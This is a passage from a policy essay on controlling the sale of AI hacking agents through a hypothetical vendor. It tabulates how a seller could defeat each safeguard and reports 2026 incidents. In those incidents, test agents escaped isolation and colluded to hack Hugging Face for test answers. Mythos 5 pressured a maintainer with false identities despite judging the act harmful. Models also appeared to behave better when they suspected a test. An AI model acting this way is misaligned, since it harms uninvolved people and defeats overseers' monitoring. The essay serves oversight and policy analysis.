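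Democracies have the same problem with their own agencies. Just Security cites press reports from June 2026 that Anthropic was helping the US National Security Agency use its model Mythos for offensive operations. A provider that refuses to supply Corvane may therefore still supply its own government, whose operations are secret and audited by other officials.

#### The journalist, the discovery and the engineer

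In the invented case, an officer enters the journalist's phone number under a false case number. The police then have the case file, Corvane has a log of the agent's actions, and the American provider has the requests the agent sent to the model. Through monitoring, any of the three could discover that the person listed as a drug trafficker spends her day interviewing politicians, and either company could stop the agent at once.

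Corvane could prevent the provider from noticing by removing names and context from requests before sending them. It could also avoid looking at its own log, because a vendor that knows less about its customers' operations may be easier to defend in court. A log held by an outside party would remove the excuse of not knowing. But the police would object to any log that put details of their investigations on foreign computers, where another country's intelligence service might obtain them, and even an honest police force would have good reason to object. This would encourage customers to buy a system that runs entirely on their own machines.

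Suppose a laboratory examines the journalist's phone eight months later and finds traces of the intrusion. If the provider kept data for only 30 days, as Anthropic does for Fable 5, its records of the attack would already have been deleted. A licence could require Corvane to arrange for longer storage. It could also require Corvane to report the misuse and penalise it for failing to do so, and the provider could end Corvane's access within hours. To escape the penalties, Corvane and the police could both claim that the agent had picked the journalist itself. A complete log would show whether this was true, but without one the claim may be impossible to disprove.

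The engineer leaves with the scaffolding but without the model. The Atlantic Council's proposal to track people from restricted firms covers officers, controlling owners and named beneficiaries. She is none of these, and Corvane may not be on any list when she leaves. A rule that covered every engineer could stop people from leaving a bad firm for a lawful job, and fear of being listed might keep them from trying. Corvane's own records of who copied which files would be better evidence than such a list. Her new company would still need a model, so a provider that recognised the scaffolding's unusual pattern of requests could refuse her. But she could rewrite parts of the scaffolding, use another provider or switch to an open-weight model.

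### If an open-weight model runs on the customer's machines

In the second version of the sale, Corvane downloads an open-weight model, trains it further on intrusion work and installs the whole system in the police agency's server room. The agency disconnects the system from Corvane after delivery.

| Step | Control | Who holds the evidence | How a determined seller could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
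| Model access | None on the download, though a licence could make Corvane name the model | Corvane | Name one model and install another |
| Investment | Screening of the American fund | The fund and company registers | Invest through a holding company |
| Licence | Testing and certification of the complete system | The licensing office | Export ordinary-looking software and let the customer add the model |
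| Reseller | Know Your Vendor disclosure and certification | Corvane and Ostrel | Have Ostrel assemble the system abroad |
| Customer | Checks before the sale, and target limits built into the software | The police agency, and Corvane until delivery | Give the customer the means to edit the limits |
| Use | A log and an automatic monitor inside the system | The police agency | Let the customer switch them off |
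| Incident | Duty to report, penalties, and refusal of the next licence | Whoever examines the journalist's phone, and the police agency | Avoid learning of the misuse, or close the company |
| Exit of staff | Tracking of officers and owners, and prosecution for theft | Corvane and the police agency | Start a new firm under somebody else's name |

Licensing is the only step that a sale makes easier. A finished system crosses a border, so a government can treat the sale as an export without first having to define remote access. The agency's copy also stays the same until somebody alters it, so the agency can't claim that the model's maker will change the product without warning. Officials could test the exact system that the police will receive.

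After delivery, almost every control depends on the customer's cooperation. Corvane could build the agent to stop working unless it received a new permission code each month, but a police agency with competent programmers, or with help from a dishonest Corvane, could remove that check. Corvane would also lack the leverage NSO has over customers who need it to supply new flaws, because Corvane's agent can look for them by itself. Its main leverage would be the promise of a better model next year, which matters only if the customer wants to buy again.

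An outside party could keep a sealed recorder on the agency's premises and compare its records with court orders once a year. The agency could then keep its secrets on site, which answers part of the objection to a foreign log. But the agency controls the building and could run a second copy of the agent on an unrecorded computer. An annual inspection would therefore work best on an agency that broadly accepts the rules and wants to show that it follows them.

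The engineer's copy is also much more dangerous in this version, because she leaves with the trained model as well as the scaffolding, and a buyer can use them without asking any provider. Limits on how much data staff can copy would help, since a capable model's files are large, but not if the leak came from the police agency, whose security Corvane's government may never have examined.

### An agent that goes beyond its instructions

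Spyware can reach the wrong person when an operator enters a number he shouldn't, but an agent can also choose a victim whom nobody selected. A 2026 report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, whose work Just Security draws on, considers highly autonomous cyber-capable agents that could operate at the level of sophisticated criminal groups. The report warns that operators may lose control because the agent's goals differ from theirs, because an adversary exploits the agent, or because several agents interact badly. Two incidents in the summer of 2026 showed milder versions of mismatched goals and bad interactions between agents.

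#### OpenAI and Hugging Face

*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a test of how well several models could exploit software flaws, with some safeguards removed. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they found a way to leave messages for one another, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. An unreleased research model did most of this. OpenAI says that "no human directed" such acts.

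The difficulty of the test contributed. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. Some agents noted in their reasoning that an attack on an outside company was probably unauthorised, but carried on. Agents also adopted goals from one another. After one agent paused over such doubts, another sent it a message telling it to go ahead and giving it a deadline.

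A monitor is of little use if the people who receive its alerts do not understand them or lack the authority to stop the work. OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke into Hugging Face. On 27 June, a security tool flagged unusual activity, and staff traced it to the test but decided they did not need to stop it, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. The intrusion took place in the second week of July. Hugging Face disclosed it publicly on 16 July, and OpenAI linked its own agents to it four days later.

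#### The British test of Mythos 5

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its incident later that month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 attempts by seven models at a hacking exercise on a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. In 10 attempts, an agent acted against real people or organisations. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

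Mythos 5 was responsible for nine of the ten events, which occurred in 21 per cent of its 43 attempts, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for the other, in 35 attempts. AISI cautions that the events were few and the conditions unusual. Mistakes in some of the instructions also led the agent to think it could not solve the exercise within the rules, although agents sometimes broke the rules even when they had what they needed.

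AISI then investigated whether Mythos 5 had known what it was doing. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the agent's summary of its work just before the attack and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They let the agent continue in a simulation and separately asked it whether an attack would do harm. With 16 such additions, the model usually answered that an attack would hurt a real person and was outside the exercise, but it still attacked every time. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 trials.

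Six of the seven models the researchers compared frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour.

#### What follows for the eight safeguards

Both companies' models were tested without their usual safeguards, which is a good reason not to expect the same behavior from an ordinary chatbot. That reason applies much less to Corvane, because a firm that sells break-ins has to remove or avoid the safeguards that block them. Its agent would run in conditions closer to these tests than to everyday use.

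Instructions alone would not be enough to limit the agent's targets. AISI (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. For Corvane, this would mean software outside the model that blocks traffic to any system not on an approved list. Such a list is easy to write for one company's network but much harder for a suspect who uses a dozen online services, each owned by someone else. The agent also needs an acceptable way to give up. Breaking into a well-protected phone may be as impossible as OpenAI's unsolved tasks, and an agent that keeps trying might target the suspect's family or employer. A limit on time and effort would be a simple precaution against this.

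Testing before a sale would catch some of this, but a good result could mislead, because an agent that behaves well when it suspects a test may behave differently on a real police operation. Järviniemi and colleagues think that a newer model, Opus 5.5, may have attacked less partly because it suspected a test of its conduct. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the experiments that re-ran the incident because it recognised the simulation too often.

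Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the common failure in that summer's incidents was a lack of monitoring. AISI's experience supports this. Its general security system detected odd traffic after up to three days of unsanctioned activity, and staff then ended every test within an hour. OpenAI's case is less simple, because people looked at an early alert and let the work continue.

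Software that reads an agent's reasoning may also miss harmful actions. In trials where models attacked, their reasoning considered the possibility of real harm in only 11 to 57 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Mythos 5 often concluded on weak grounds that its victim was fictional. A monitor that relied on this reasoning could accept the same conclusion, so it would also need to check the agent's actions against the approved list.

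An agent is hardest to shut down when it works secretly inside someone else's network. Regular messages to its operator could expose it, so a customer may prefer an agent that stays silent for days. The operator then can't stop it in time. The agent could carry its own timer and a separate monitor that can end the operation, though a mistake in either could end a lawful operation or let a dangerous one continue. A secret signal that stops the agent from outside would also help, until an opponent discovered it.

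### Model maker, vendor or customer

Suppose now that Corvane's agent fails to get into the journalist's phone and breaks into her sister's employer instead, which nobody ordered it to do. The employer wants compensation, and a prosecutor wants to know whether anyone committed a crime.

*The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that American law is unclear on whether AI companies are liable when their agents hack. People who want the companies to face consequences have proposed using the main anti-hacking statute, the Federal Trade Commission's rules or a new law. Lawsuits are possible, but some legal experts interviewed in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) said a criminal case would be extremely hard to prove without evidence that a company designed its models to hack other networks. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and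 security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared a company that did not intend the hacking to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked, not wanting anyone to get hurt but knowing what the animal could do.

The tiger comparison is harsher for Corvane, which trained its agent to attack. Corvane could not claim that it never meant the agent to break into networks, though it could still deny that it meant the agent to break into this particular one. A court would have to decide whether the intention to hack one target extends to another that the agent chose on the way.

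OpenAI itself had made the model, built the test and run the agents, so there was little doubt about whose agents they were. Hugging Face chose not to sue, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. But *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that by the end of September OpenAI faced a lawsuit over its agents' attacks, and Anthropic was warning that liability for autonomous AI remained an open legal question.

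The British test is closer to a sale because it divided the roles. Anthropic supplied the model, and AISI, a state body, chose the task, opened the internet connection and had the filters switched off. Afterwards, AISI admitted that it should have reconsidered internet access sooner, and Anthropic studied why its model acted as it did. These separate reviews worked because both were willing to disclose their records and nobody had suffered a serious loss, whereas Corvane and the police would have strong reasons to blame each other.

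Each of the three could fairly answer for a different part:

- **The police agency** should answer for the journalist, whom it chose. In practice it may be immune from suits abroad, and a court in its own country may be unwilling to hear one.
- **Corvane** is the best candidate for the attack on the employer. It chose the model, built the scaffolding and could have added limits on targets, a timer and a log. It also ran the agent in the hosted version, and the WhatsApp ruling against NSO supports holding a vendor liable for access that it builds and runs. The argument is weaker if the police ran the agent on their own machines and removed its limits.
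- **The model's maker** should share the responsibility if it knew about Corvane's business and reduced the safeguards for it. If Corvane deceived the maker, the case is much weaker. Making providers pay for every deception would probably lead them to refuse honest security testers as well. The maker of an open-weight model may never have heard of Corvane.

This division depends on knowing whether the agent followed an order, so the log is as important for liability as it is for safety. A law or licence could presume that the vendor is responsible for anything its agent does unless a complete log shows that the customer ordered it or tampered with the system. Corvane would lose money if it failed to keep records. It would also have a reason to refuse customers who would not allow a log, or to charge them more. The presumption would be hard on a vendor whose customer destroyed the log, but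 the vendor could see that risk before signing the contract. A small firm may not be able to pay for the damage its agent does, so the licence could also require a bond or insurance.

*AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that two US senators, Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, have introduced a bill that would extend the anti-hacking statute to "AI agent operators". In the hosted version of this sale, the police set the goal, Corvane runs the scaffolding, and the provider's computers produce each decision. Any of the three might count as an operator under a loose definition, but a narrow definition could exclude the company best able to prevent the harm.

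The employer would also have to learn of the attack. *Media Monitor* notes that AI laws in California, New York and Illinois require developers to report only "critical safety incidents", which involve more than 50 deaths or injuries, $1 billion in damage, or deception that materially increases catastrophic risks. A break-in at one employer would fall far below those thresholds. OpenAI did not disclose two earlier incidents involving its agents until outside researchers found them, and the law probably did not require it to. Just Security's eighth safeguard would partly close this gap by requiring a company to report any operation that exceeded its limits, whatever the damage.

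None of these rules would be easy to apply to the engineer's copy. Lopez (2026) argues in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* that corporate liability does not cover agents without an owner. The copied agent would have an owner at first, because somebody would be running it, but investigators might not know who. If that person also lost control of the agent, there would be nobody a court could order to stop it. Cloud companies and network operators would then have to find the machines it was using and disconnect them.
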